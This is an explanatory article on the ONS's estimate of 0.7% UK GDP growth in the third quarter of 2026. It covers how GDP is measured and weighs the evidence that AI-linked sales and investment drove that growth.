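# UK GDP growth of 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026 and the part played by AI

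## What the November 2026 figures said and how GDP is measured

UK gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services the country produces in a period, grew by 0.7% between July and September 2026, after adjusting for inflation. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, published this estimate on 12 November in its *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026). GDP had grown by 0.6% in the first quarter and 0.5% in the second, and in the third it was 1.9% higher than a year earlier. GDP per head, the total divided by the population, also rose by 0.7% in the quarter and was up 1.7% on the year, so population growth explains little of the increase.

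In *UK economy expands by most in 2-1/2 years in Q3*, Abdulla and Milliken (2026) reported for Reuters that the 0.7% growth matched the agency's poll of economists and was the strongest for any calendar quarter since the start of 2024. GDP had been nearly flat in the second half of 2025. In Xinhua's *UK GDP up 0.7 pct in Q3* (2026), Stuart Morrison of the British Chambers of Commerce, a business group, said the UK had last had three consecutive quarters of at least 0.5% growth during the 2021–22 recovery from the pandemic.

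Much of the interest in the release came from the ONS's remarks on artificial intelligence (AI). Its chief economist, Grant Fitzner, attributed the growth "almost entirely" to services and singled out computer programming, which had its fastest growth in three years. He added: "We continue to see evidence that AI linked businesses helped to boost this sector." In a fuller version of the statement carried by Xinhua, he also credited leasing, property management, accountancy, employment agencies and car dealerships. In its written bulletin, the ONS said that many of the computer programming businesses that reported the largest increases in sales work on AI and cloud computing (renting out computing power over the internet). But it added that the way it collects data makes the effect difficult to quantify, so there is no official figure for how much of the 0.7% came from AI.

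The economy grew even though war between the United States and Iran had pushed up energy costs. In April, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) described the outlook for global energy prices as highly uncertain. The Bank, which sets UK interest rates, held its main rate at 3.75% that month and raised rates in the week before the GDP release. In September, The Irish Times' *UK economy unexpectedly grew 0.4% in July boosted by AI boom* (2026) reported that oil prices had surged and borrowing costs had risen. The finance minister, John Healey, presented his first budget on 28 October. In the run-up to the budget, consumer confidence had its sharpest monthly fall since April 2020, and retail sales volumes fell in September.

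### The three measures of GDP

Statisticians can measure GDP by adding up what businesses and public services produce, what people and organisations spend, or what workers and owners earn. An invented example shows why the three totals should agree. A sawmill that buys no inputs sells timber for £40 to a furniture maker, who builds a table and sells it to a household for £100.

- **Output.** The sawmill has produced £40 of value. The furniture maker has produced £60, the price of the table minus the timber. Economists call this difference value added: what a business produces minus the goods and services it buys in and uses up. The total is £100.
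- **Spending.** The household has spent £100 on a finished product. The £40 for timber does not count again, because the price of the table already includes it.
- **Income.** The £40 and the £60 go to the workers and owners of the two businesses as wages and profits, which again makes £100.

The national accounts do the same for the whole economy, with some extra terms for taxes and trade. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks the quality of UK official figures, sets out the components as follows:

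| Measure | How it adds up to GDP |
|---|---|
| Output | Output, minus the goods and services that producers use up, plus taxes on products, minus subsidies on products |
| Spending | Final consumption, plus investment (including changes in stocks), plus exports, minus imports |
| Income | Employees' pay, plus profits and the income of the self-employed, plus taxes on production, minus subsidies on production |

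In practice the totals differ because each measure uses its own surveys and administrative records, and the ONS accepts that all of them contain errors and omissions. For 2025, growth ranged from 1.1% to 1.4% across the three measures, and the published figure is 1.2%.

The ONS usually reconciles the three measures by balancing them into an average. For the latest two quarters it gives priority to the output measure, because it has far more data on output at that stage. Tax records of company profits, for example, arrive about two years late, and the survey of household spending has low response rates. The monthly GDP estimates use output data alone (ONS, 2024). They show growth of 0.4% in July, none in August and 0.2% in September.

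The ONS sets the growth rate from output, then brings the other two measures into line with it using "alignment adjustments". In the third quarter it added about £2.4 billion to the change in businesses' stocks of goods on the spending side, and £2.9 billion to company profits on the income side. It aims to keep such adjustments within £3 billion either way. The 0.7% growth in the spending measure is therefore not independent confirmation of the 0.7% growth in output.

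The output measure should track value added, but the ONS does not yet have final figures for what businesses bought in. It uses turnover (sales, which businesses report by survey) and output as a stand-in, and assumes that each industry's purchases keep the same ratio to its output that the ONS calculated in 2024. If the furniture maker's sales rise from £100 to £110, this method raises its value added in proportion, from £60 to £66. But if its timber bill has also risen, from £40 to £50, its true value added is still £60, and the ONS can correct the error only when it has collected the detailed accounts. The same error could occur with an AI company whose bills for computing power grow faster than its sales.

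The ONS accepts these shortcuts because of its timetable. It publishes a first quarterly estimate around six weeks after the quarter ends and the full quarterly accounts at 12 to 13 weeks, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Economic Growth statistics*. The next release for the third quarter of 2026 is due on 22 December.

### What the growth rates compare

Before adjustment for inflation, GDP rose 1.4% in the third quarter. Part of that rise came from higher prices, which the ONS tracks with the GDP deflator, a price index that covers everything in GDP, including investment goods, government services and exports as well as household shopping. The deflator rose 0.7%, so the volume of goods and services grew by about 0.7% (1.014 ÷ 1.007), which is the headline rate. The table gives the ONS's figures for each quarter since the start of 2025, as percentage changes on the previous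 quarter.

| Quarter | GDP before removing inflation | GDP deflator | GDP after inflation | GDP per head after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Q3 2025 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The ONS also removes regular calendar effects. Shops sell more before Christmas and factories slow down in August, so the raw figures would rise and fall every year for reasons unrelated to the economy's health. In seasonal adjustment, the ONS estimates the usual pattern in each detailed series, removes it, and then adds the adjusted series together. Some seasonal pattern can remain and distort the total, so the ONS tests for it. It found no statistically significant seasonal pattern in its totals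 from 1955 up to the third quarter of 2026.

The 0.7% and 1.9% growth rates both measure GDP in the third quarter of 2026, but against different periods. The quarterly rate of 0.7% compares July to September with April to June. The 1.9% compares it with July to September 2025, so it covers four quarters of growth, including one in which growth was zero. A growth rate for a calendar year, such as the 1.2% for 2025, compares the whole of that year with the whole of the year before. American statisticians usually quote the annualised rate, which is what a quarter's growth would amount to if it continued for a year. On that basis the UK's 0.7% would be about 2.8%.

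### How a contribution to growth works

Economists calculate an industry's contribution to GDP growth, in percentage points, by multiplying its share of GDP by its own growth rate.

A hypothetical industry that makes up 10% of GDP and grows 3% in a quarter would contribute 0.10 × 3, or 0.3 percentage points, to GDP growth. If GDP grew 0.7%, the rest of the economy contributed the other 0.4 points. An industry three times the size would need to grow only 1% to contribute as much, so even very fast growth in a small industry may hardly change the total.

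An industry's contribution to growth is safer to give in percentage points than as a share of total growth, because the share depends heavily on what happens in other industries. The invented industry contributed 0.3 percentage points of the 0.7% growth, or 43% of it. If another industry had shrunk so that GDP grew only 0.3%, the invented industry would have accounted for all of the growth while still growing by the same 3%.

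The method also works for categories of spending, with imports subtracted. But output and spending are two ways of dividing up the same total, so an industry's contribution on the output side cannot be added to investment's contribution on the spending side. Much of the investment may consist of that industry's products, which would then be counted twice.

### Three routes from AI to GDP

Selling AI, investing in it and using it can each raise GDP, and the effects appear in different parts of the national accounts.

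A UK business that sells AI or cloud services adds to the output of its industry, often listed in official statistics as "computer programming, consultancy and related activities". If the customer is abroad, the sale is an export and GDP rises. If the customer is another UK business, the cost of the service is deducted from that customer's value added, so in the final accounts total GDP rises only if the customer produces more or the service replaces an import. In the early estimates, however, the ONS holds the ratio of purchases to output fixed, so the seller's extra turnover can raise measured GDP while the customer's extra cost goes unrecorded until fuller data arrive.

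Investment in AI means spending on lasting assets such as data centres, servers and software. It counts as fixed investment in the spending measure of GDP. How much it adds to UK GDP at the time depends on where the equipment comes from. A server bought from Taiwan raises investment and imports by the same amount, and because imports are subtracted from GDP, the two cancel out. The work of building the data centre that houses it does add to UK output.

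The use of AI is the hardest to see in the figures. A law firm whose staff draft contracts with an AI tool may handle more cases in the same hours, but the gain is recorded as growth in legal services, not attributed to AI. If the firm handles the same number of cases in fewer hours, its productivity rises but GDP does not, unless the freed time is used to produce something else. Using AI is the route that matters most for living standards in the long run, because better ways of working remain even if booms in sales and investment end.

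Fitzner's statement and the ONS bulletin concern the first route. Their evidence is the turnover reported by businesses that sell AI-linked services. The ONS did not attribute the quarter's growth to investment in AI or to firms elsewhere in the economy getting more done with it.

Many of the reports that followed attributed the growth differently from the ONS. IBTimes UK's *UK GDP Jumps 0.7% as AI Investment Helps Drive Fastest Quarterly Growth* (2026) named investment in its headline, although the line beneath it referred to strong services activity, including "AI and cloud-related businesses". A report from the French agency AFP, published as Cyprus News Agency's *Ανάπτυξη 0,7% της βρετανικής οικονομίας το γ΄τρίμηνο λόγω ΑΙ* (2026), said that spending linked to the AI boom had helped offset the cost of the Iran war. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدفع الاقتصاد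 البريطاني لتسجيل أقوى نمو منذ مطلع 2024* (2026), credited higher business spending as the use of AI expands, which combines the second and third routes. Euronews' *UK economy grows 0.7% in third quarter as AI demand lifts output* (2026) stayed closer to the ONS, referring to demand for AI and cloud computing.

The investment version has some basis. Abdulla and Milliken reported that a week earlier the Bank of England had attributed some of the economy's strength to spending on AI. But that is the Bank's judgement, and the ONS's figures for the quarter don't obviously support it, since total business investment grew 0.4%, more slowly than GDP.

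## Evidence from company sales: which industries grew

Services accounted for nearly all of the growth between July and September 2026. According to the ONS, their output rose by 0.9%, while production (manufacturing, mining, energy and water) rose by 0.1% and construction fell by 0.7%. Services make up about four-fifths of the UK economy, so they contributed about 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth of 0.7%.

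The ONS divides the economy into 20 subsectors, 14 of them in services, and divides each subsector into industries. These are the main growth rates it published for the quarter:

| Part of the economy | Growth in Q3 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| **Services** | **0.9** |
| Administrative and support services | 4.1 |
| – of which rental and leasing | 6.6 |
| Information and communication | 2.1 |
| – of which computer programming | 4.4 |
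| Education | −0.5 |
| Accommodation and food services | −0.5 |
| **Production** | **0.1** |
| Manufacturing | 0.9 |
| – of which computer, electronic and optical products | 4.6 |
| Mining and quarrying | −2.2 |
| Electricity and gas supply | −2.1 |
| Water supply and waste | −1.5 |
| **Construction** | **−0.7** |

Output rose in 13 of the 20 subsectors. Services that sell mainly to other businesses grew by 1.0%, twice as fast as those that sell to consumers. Output fell by 1.9% in restaurants, cafés and pubs, and new private housebuilding fell by 4.7%. Alpesh Paleja of the Confederation of British Industry told Xinhua that activity was more subdued outside information and communication and professional services.

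Rental and leasing grew fastest of the industries in the table, and its growth has no obvious link to AI. Fitzner attributed it to the leasing of cars and of intellectual property, such as patents and brand names. Fitzner did not mention computer equipment, which some leasing companies also rent out.

A link to AI is more plausible in computer, electronic and optical products, which made the largest contribution to manufacturing growth. In the second quarter the industry's output was 10.7% higher than a year earlier. That made it the fastest-growing of the 13 branches of manufacturing for the first time since early 2017, according to Reuters' *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy’s performance* (2026). But the industry also makes measuring instruments, navigation equipment and other goods that have little to do with AI. It is also small. Even if it made up 1% of GDP, growth of 4.6% would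 have added less than 0.05 percentage points to GDP growth.

### How much computer programming contributed

The ONS bulletin gives the computer programming industry's growth rate but not its weight in GDP, so its contribution has to be estimated. Reuters reported that information and communication, the subsector that includes computer programming, contributed almost half of the 0.4% growth first estimated for the second quarter, or a little under 0.2 percentage points. The subsector grew by 2.7% that quarter, according to the ONS's *Index of Services, UK* (2026), which implies a weight of about 7% (0.19 ÷ 2.7). At that weight, the subsector's 2.1% growth in the third quarter contributed about 0.15 points.

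Computer programming shares the subsector with telecoms, publishing, broadcasting, film and information services. If it makes up 4% of GDP, it contributed about 0.18 points (0.04 × 4.4). That is more than the whole subsector's 0.15, so the other industries together must have shrunk by about 1%. If it makes up 3% of GDP, it contributed about 0.13 points and the others grew slightly. Both estimates are consistent with the ONS's remark that computer programming was the main reason the subsector grew. A reasonable range is 0.13 to 0.18 points, or about a fifth to a quarter of the quarter's GDP growth.

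That range covers every business in the industry, including those that maintain payroll systems or advise on office networks. AI-linked firms could have contributed more than the top of the range, because falling sales at ordinary software firms may have offset some of the AI-linked growth and because some AI-linked firms belong to other industries.

Administrative and support services probably contributed more than information and communication, the subsector that includes computer programming. The ONS lists them first among the largest contributors. If the list is in order of size, they contributed at least 0.15 points and, with growth of 4.1%, must make up at least 3.6% of GDP. Leasing's share of this contribution is less clear. Rental and leasing grew by 6.6%, so it would need a weight of about 2.3% to contribute 0.15 points by itself. The third subsector on the list is professional,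 scientific and technical activities, which includes accountancy.

Industries other than computer programming contributed between 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points of the 0.7% growth. That alone would be a respectable quarter by recent UK standards, so it is hard to attribute most of the growth to AI on the evidence of sales.

### Growth since the start of 2026

Computer programming has grown quickly all year. Reuters reported growth of 3.8% in the first quarter and 3.7% in the second. Administrative and support services shrank in both quarters before jumping in the third.

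| Growth on the previous quarter (%) | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programming | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Administrative and support services | −1.0 | −0.9 | 4.1 |
| All services | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Production | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Construction | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| GDP | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

These figures come from releases between May and November, and the ONS may have revised some of the industry rates since. On the published figures, computer programming's output grew by about 12% in three quarters, while GDP grew by about 1.8%. The industry makes up 3% to 4% of GDP, so it contributed between 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points of that 1.8%. This fits the ONS's description of it as the largest driver of GDP growth across 2026.

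Computer programming was less prominent in the first quarter, when the ONS bulletin named wholesale and retail trade as the largest contributor to services growth, with a rise of 2.0%. Wholesale and retail is a whole subsector, much bigger than computer programming, so it can contribute more in a single quarter while growing half as fast. Computer programming leads over the year because it has grown strongly in every quarter.

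The same steadiness means it explains little of the rise in GDP growth from 0.5% to 0.7%. Its contribution was already between 0.11 and 0.15 points in the second quarter and rose by only 0.02 or 0.03 points in the third. Administrative and support services went from shrinking by 0.9% to growing by 4.1%. The subsector has a weight of at least 3.6%, so that swing added at least about 0.18 points to GDP growth, nearly all of the improvement. Part of the swing was a recovery from an earlier fall. The ONS had attributed the subsector's first-quarter fall mainly to leasing and employment agencies, and by the third quarter its output was only about 2% higher than at the end of 2025.

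AI-linked sales may help to explain why the UK has grown at a decent pace throughout 2026, but they do not explain well why growth in the third quarter was the fastest since early 2024. Headline writers who credited AI with the third-quarter figure confused it with growth over the year as a whole.

### How the ONS collects sales figures

The ONS chooses which businesses to survey from a register compiled from VAT, payroll tax and company records, according to *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (2026), its article on how AI infrastructure appears in official statistics. It typically surveys every business above a certain size and a sample of smaller ones, then scales up the sample's answers to represent the rest. The main source for short-term estimates of service industries is the Monthly Business Survey, which collects turnover figures from businesses. In some industries, the ONS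 adds turnover from VAT returns.

VAT data cover many more businesses than a survey can, but they arrive late. The ONS first used VAT data for January to March 2026 in its *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026), published on 30 September. On the same timetable, it would first use VAT data for the third quarter around the end of March 2027. The ONS also receives late and corrected survey replies. These were among the reasons it gave for revising its output figures in September, when its estimate of second-quarter GDP growth rose from 0.4% to 0.5%.

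The ONS has not explained how it learned that many of the fastest-growing computer programming businesses work on AI and cloud computing. Most likely, survey staff looked up what the companies do or asked them why their sales had risen so much, since staff know which company sent each return. Business surveys routinely check unusually large rises because they may be typing errors.

Even when a company is known to do AI work, its turnover doesn't show how much of its growth came from AI. The ONS collects data for a "reporting unit", which may be one office or a whole group of sites, and the unit reports its activities together. For example, an IT company's sales might rise from £200 million to £230 million. If its AI sales grew from £20 million to £60 million while sales from its older business fell from £180 million to £170 million, AI accounts for more than the whole increase. If its AI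 sales grew from £20 million to £25 million and sales from its older business grew from £180 million to £205 million, AI accounts for a sixth of the increase.

This is probably what the ONS means when it says it cannot quantify the effect because of the "nature of our data collection". To measure it, the ONS would have to ask businesses to split their turnover by product, using a definition of AI that they could all apply. Many would find that hard. For example, a company that adds an AI assistant to its accounting software and raises the subscription price has no obvious way to say how much of the new price is for AI.

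The evidence is also selective. The ONS referred to the businesses with the largest increases in turnover, and a growing industry always has some businesses with large increases. If many of these are AI-linked, that is a good sign that demand for AI is strong. But AI-linked firms could also be common among the businesses whose sales fell, about which the ONS has published nothing. In that case, some of the growth among the top businesses would come from customers switching suppliers. The ONS's remark is therefore good evidence that AI-linked sales raised the industry's growth, though it is weak evidence of how much.

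### Why no industry code isolates AI

UK statisticians sort businesses with the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), a list of numbered industries. The version in use dates from 2007, long before AI services were a large business. The government's *Economic estimates digital sector annual 2010 to 2024* lists four subdivisions of code 62, computer programming: 62.01 (programming), 62.02 (consultancy), 62.03 (management of clients' computer facilities) and 62.09 (other IT services). A company that trains AI models and one that writes booking software for hairdressers could both belong in 62.01. The *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex*, also a government publication, confirms that no formal SIC code defines AI activity and that researchers had to use experimental methods to find it.

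A new code for AI would solve only part of the problem, because the ONS classifies each reporting unit by its dominant activity. If a bank builds its own AI system to detect fraud, all its output still counts as financial services. Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI and cloud services run, would normally fall under code 63.11, data processing and hosting. But if a property company owns several data centres and earns most of its money from offices, the ONS records all its activity under real estate. A cloud provider's sales may appear under code 62, code 63 or another industry's code, depending on what else the company does.

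Some AI-linked activity produces no sales. For example, a retailer that runs AI in its own data centre does not pay itself for the service. It should have lower costs than a competitor that rents computing power, and therefore higher value added, but turnover data would not show this gain.

Statisticians have revised the classification to create SIC 2026. The ONS plans to use it in the national accounts no earlier than the 2031 edition of the Blue Book, its annual volume of detailed accounts. The ONS does not expect the change to make data centres easier to identify, because it will still classify units by their dominant activity.

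### The planned AI thematic account

The ONS plans to overcome the limits of the industry classification with a separate set of figures for AI. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised on 21 September 2026, sets out the plan. A thematic account regroups items from across the national accounts around one subject, without changing the rules or the totals. For example, a tourism account would combine the parts of hotels, airlines, restaurants and museums that serve visitors, even though tourism is not an industry in the SIC.

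The AI account is meant to track investment in AI, its production and its use across the economy. These are close to the three routes by which AI can affect GDP, and official figures for each would make them much harder to confuse. The ONS plans to build the account from products, and has identified several categories that it considers relevant to AI. This suits the problem better than working from industries, because a product category can include the AI services of an accountancy firm as well as those of a software company, and can leave out the software company's other work.

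The ONS says its figures on the subject so far are not official statistics, and it still has to resolve difficulties of definition, data, residency and ownership. Residency matters because GDP counts production by businesses based in the UK, whoever owns them, and AI services are easily sold across borders. For example, a London law firm may subscribe, through a sales office in Dublin, to an AI model developed in California and run on computers in Wales. Statisticians have to decide how much of the subscription is UK output and how much is an import. Ownership raises similar questions because one company may own a data centre's building while another owns the servers in it.

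The UK compiles GDP under the System of National Accounts 2008, an international standard that covers software and research but does not mention AI. The 2025 edition adds AI, data and cloud computing. Coyle and Poquiz, economists at the University of Cambridge, note that the new edition treats AI as a distinct asset, but they argue that statisticians will still struggle to value investment in AI, its inputs and what it produces. One gap they identify is in tracking inputs bought from abroad, which also affects the third-quarter figures.

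### When costs grow faster than sales

Even perfect sales data would not show exactly how much the industry contributed to GDP, because the early figures use each industry's 2024 ratio of inputs to output. Relying on that older ratio is their main weakness for a fast-growing industry whose costs are changing.

Suppose an AI company has sales of £100 million and spends £40 million on inputs, mostly computing power. Its sales then rise to £150 million, while its spending on inputs rises to £85 million because customers use the service more heavily.

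| £ million | Before | After, with the ratio fixed | After, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Inputs | 40 | 60 | 85 |
| Value added | 60 | 90 | 65 |

The fixed ratio gives growth in value added of 50%, but the true figure is about 8%, so the early estimate is £25 million too high. The error is the same size whether the company buys its computing power in Britain or abroad. But if the supplier is British, its own value added also rises, so the UK gets some real growth from the extra spending, which would count as US growth if the supplier were American.

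The example is deliberately extreme. Costs would have to rise quickly across thousands of businesses, most of which do ordinary IT work, for the estimate to be that wrong for the whole industry. Suppose that inputs were 40% of the industry's sales in 2024. Sales grew by 4.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and the ONS assumes that inputs did too. If inputs actually grew by 7.7%, the industry's true growth was half the published rate, and GDP growth was overstated by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Inputs would have had to grow by 11% in three months for the industry not to have grown at all.

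AI companies' costs may have risen faster than their sales. Many UK companies sell products that run on large American firms' models and computers, and they pay for the computing they use. If their own customers pay a flat monthly fee and start giving the software longer and harder tasks, costs rise without any increase in sales. A young company may also sell at a loss to win customers. However, the price of a given amount of AI work has been falling, and a company with more customers can spread its fixed costs and negotiate discounts.

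The best available figures favour the optimistic side, though they are old. In the *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, a government publication, the consultancy Perspective Economics estimated the revenue and value added of AI companies in the UK:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 3,170 | 3,713 | 5,862 |
| Revenue (£ billion) | 10.6 | 14.2 | 23.9 |
| Value added (£ billion) | 3.7 | 5.8 | 11.8 |
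| Value added as a share of revenue | 35% | 41% | 49% |

The ratio rose substantially between 2023 and 2024, whereas in the worked example it fell. Applying the 2023 ratio to 2024 revenue would have given an estimate of £9.8 billion for value added, which is £2 billion too low. If the ratio kept rising into 2026, the ONS may be understating these companies' growth.

This evidence is limited. The number of companies rose by 58% in 2024, so part of the change in the ratio may reflect which companies the researchers included. The figures also end before the boom of 2026, and heavier use of AI since then may have changed what companies spend on computing.

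The study also identifies an error that arises when companies with high costs relative to sales grow faster than the rest of their industry. Their growth raises the industry's average ratio of costs to sales, even if no company's own ratio changes. AI companies generated 49p of value added per £1 of revenue in 2024. If the average for computer programming were 60p and AI companies made all the extra sales, the ONS would count 60p of value added for each extra £1 instead of the true 49p, overstating growth from AI by more than a fifth. The 60p is an assumption, but the problem arises whenever AI companies have higher costs relative to sales than the rest of their industry.

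Import data provide only a weak check for now. Payments to foreign cloud providers count as imports of services, but until early 2027 the first estimate of GDP relies on forecasts of the results of the survey that covers about half of the UK's trade in services. Services imports grew by an estimated 2.1% in the third quarter, which the ONS attributed mainly to financial and "other business" services, without mentioning computing. Payments for foreign computing power could have surged without appearing in these figures.

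Prices are another source of error and could make growth look too low. If an AI service becomes much more capable at the same price, customers get more for their money, but turnover doesn't rise. Unless the price index accounts for the improvement, measured output won't rise either. Coyle and Poquiz count quality changes among the main gaps in measuring AI.

The ONS will replace its assumption about inputs when it compiles supply and use tables for 2026, which compare what each industry sells with what every other industry buys. Its latest ratios are for 2024, so it appears to need about two years to produce them. The ONS may therefore not know the true value added of computer programming in the third quarter until late 2028.

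## Evidence from spending: households, investment and imports

In the spending measure of GDP, most of the growth came from household spending and fixed investment, the category that includes AI investment. Fixed investment grew by 1.7%, well above the 0.7% for GDP, but business investment grew by only 0.4%. The rise in fixed investment therefore seems to be weak evidence for the headlines that credited AI investment with the quarter's growth.

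The ONS bulletin gives a growth rate for each type of spending but shows the contributions to GDP growth only in a chart, so the contributions in the table below are estimates based on the size of each component. Trading Economics (2026), a website that republishes official data, put household consumption at £419 billion, fixed investment at £138 billion and GDP at £711 billion in the first quarter. Household consumption was therefore 59% of GDP and fixed investment 19%. Exports and imports are each about a third of GDP, and government consumption is just over a fifth.

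| Type of spending | Growth in Q3 2026 (%) | Estimated contribution to GDP growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Government consumption | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Fixed investment | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Exports | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Imports (subtracted) | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Change in stocks | – | 0.6 |
| Valuables and other items (the remainder) | – | −0.6 |
| **GDP** | **0.7** | **0.7** |

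Households spent more on transport and housing, neither of which has much to do with AI. A household's subscription to an AI chatbot counts as consumption, but if the seller is abroad it also counts as an import, so it adds nothing to UK GDP. Government consumption rose mainly in public administration, defence and health.

GDP includes the amount by which stocks rise or fall in the quarter, because goods that businesses make and store are part of output. The effect on growth depends on how that amount compares with the previous quarter's. Businesses ran down their stocks by £3.4 billion in the second quarter and by £2.0 billion in the third, and the smaller fall added about 0.2 points to growth. The other 0.4 points of the contribution from stocks came from the alignment adjustment, which the ONS uses to make spending match output. It took £0.7 billion off stocks in the second quarter and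 added £2.4 billion in the third. Without that swing, the spending data would have shown GDP growth of about 0.3%.

The other components add up to about 0.7 points, so something else must have offset the 0.6 points from stocks. It was most likely valuables, such as gold held as a store of wealth. The ONS groups them with stocks in its chart, and the gold trade can swing sharply from one quarter to the next.

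### Business investment

Business investment, which excludes housing and the capital spending of central and local government, makes up over half of all fixed investment, according to Financial News' *UK business investment rises 0.4% in third quarter, slowing from 1.8%* (2026). If the share is 55%, businesses invest about £76 billion a quarter. Growth of 0.4% would then add £0.3 billion, or 0.04 percentage points of GDP growth.

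Total fixed investment rose by about £2.3 billion, so about £2 billion of that came from outside business investment. Housing is an unlikely source because private housebuilding fell. That leaves government investment and an adjustment that the ONS made to the total.

The ONS named "other machinery and equipment" and transport equipment as the main drivers of fixed investment. It is unclear whether the first category includes computers, because some ONS tables list computers and telecoms equipment separately from other machinery, while others combine them. Even if it does, it also includes much else. An ONS spokesperson told Reuters that part of the strong machinery spending in the second quarter was government spending on weapons systems. Defence purchases could also explain why fixed investment grew so much faster than business investment in the third quarter, though the ONS has not said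 so.

Total business investment could have risen only slightly despite a large rise in AI investment if businesses cut other investment. To add 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth, AI investment would have had to rise by about £1.4 billion, and all other business investment would have had to fall by £1.1 billion, or around 1.5%. That is possible, as the British Chambers of Commerce told Xinhua that a few larger firms were investing while most smaller ones had stopped. But AI would then have kept business investment from falling, which is a weaker claim than that it drove the quarter's growth.

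The timing is also wrong. Business investment growth has slowed through 2026, while GDP grew fastest in the third quarter.

| Growth on the previous quarter (%) | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment | about 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| GDP | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The first-quarter figure combines the ONS's June estimate of 0.9% growth with a later upward revision of 2.1 percentage points reported by Financial News.

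### Late survey replies and the £1 billion adjustment

The 0.4% could still change a lot. It comes mainly from a quarterly survey of the lasting assets that businesses bought and sold. The ONS's *Business investment in the UK* (2026) gives a response rate of 62.6% for the third quarter so far. The rate is usually about 77.5% by the time of the revised results, which are due on 22 December.

Businesses tend to report large spending later than small spending, so a company that has just spent £500 million on a data centre is more likely to be missing from the first estimate than one that has bought a few laptops. To allow for this, the ONS added a "bias adjustment" of £2.8 billion to the third-quarter figure. It removes the adjustment once the late replies are in, so the growth rate compares a third quarter that includes £2.8 billion of estimated spending with a second quarter that doesn't.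 If the adjustment is 10% too high, business investment hardly grew, and if it is 10% too low, investment grew twice as fast as the first estimate shows.

Financial News reported that the ONS had revised business investment growth by an average of 0.6 percentage points a quarter since the start of 2025. That is more than the business investment growth the ONS estimates for the third quarter of 2026.

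The largest of these revisions may have involved software. The first estimates for early 2026 showed a decline in intellectual property products, the category that contains software, databases and research. By September the ONS attributed its 2.1-point upward revision to the same category. A similar revision to the third quarter would strengthen the case that AI investment contributed to growth.

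The ONS made a separate "balancing adjustment" of £1 billion to fixed investment as a whole. It uses such adjustments where it has little data and has to rely on forecasts, to help the three measures of GDP agree. The effect on growth is simple to estimate:

- Fixed investment is about £138 billion a quarter, so 1.7% growth is an increase of about £2.3 billion.
- If the second quarter contained no such adjustment, £1 billion of that increase is the adjustment. It accounts for about 0.7 of the 1.7 percentage points, and fixed investment would otherwise have grown by about 1.0%.
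- In GDP terms, the adjustment is worth about 0.14 points of the 0.3 that fixed investment contributed.

If the second quarter contained a similar adjustment, the effect on growth would be smaller, because growth depends only on the change between quarters. The £1 billion may well be real spending that the surveys missed. But the ONS arrived at it by comparing totals, without identifying purchases, so it can't be evidence that anyone bought servers.

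### Computer hardware and the investment recovery

The best official evidence for an AI investment boom comes from the second quarter. Reuters reported in August that spending on plant and machinery across the economy reached £22.1 billion that quarter, close to a record set in early 2022, when businesses timed their purchases around tax breaks. The ONS spokesperson who mentioned weapons also cited computer hardware, and the ONS's survey of businesses showed a strong increase in hardware investment. Andrew Wishart, an economist at the bank Berenberg, took this as a sign that building computing power for AI had raised business investment.

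Equipment spending was already growing before 2026. Business investment in information and communications technology (ICT) and other machinery rose by 7.0% in 2025, compared with 4.3% for business investment as a whole, according to *UK business investment 1st quarter 2026* by the MTA, a trade association for manufacturing technology.

Wishart's reading is reasonable for the second quarter, but in the revised results the largest contributor to business investment was "other buildings and structures", according to Financial News. That category covers everything from data centres to warehouses. A surge in one quarter adds to growth in the next only if spending rises again. If businesses buy £2 billion more computer hardware in the second quarter and then keep buying at the new rate, hardware contributes nothing to growth in the third.

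*AI and growth* (Allas, 2026) reports that business investment grew by 3.7% a year after inflation over the two years to the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.5% a year over the previous two. The information and communication sector was one of the largest contributors to the recovery. But the quarterly data divide business investment into only 15 broad sectors, which is too coarse to show whether AI was the cause.

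Allas therefore turned to annual data, which run to 2025 and cover the whole economy. The data divide investment into 62 industry groups and 10 asset types, giving 620 combinations. Allas sorted these by how likely they were to involve AI. For example, computer hardware, software and research in the computer programming and data industries went into "probably", and software in every other industry went into "possibly". Transport equipment went into "unlikely" in every industry, and housing had its own category.

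| Category | Growth per year, 2019–22 (%) | Growth per year, 2022–25 (%) | Share of the increase in non-housing investment, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably AI-related | 1.7 | 13.7 | about 13% |
| Possibly AI-related | 4.2 | 6.4 | about two-thirds |
| Unlikely to be AI-related | – | 0.6 | about a fifth |

The last share is the remainder after the other two. These shares leave a very wide range for AI's part in the recovery. If all the "possibly" investment were for AI, AI would account for about 80% of the increase. If none of it were, AI would account for at most 13%, because the "probably" category also includes ordinary IT spending. Most of the uncertainty comes from software. For example, a bank's spending on a new payments system and on an AI model to detect fraud would both be recorded as software investment, with no distinction between them in the official data.

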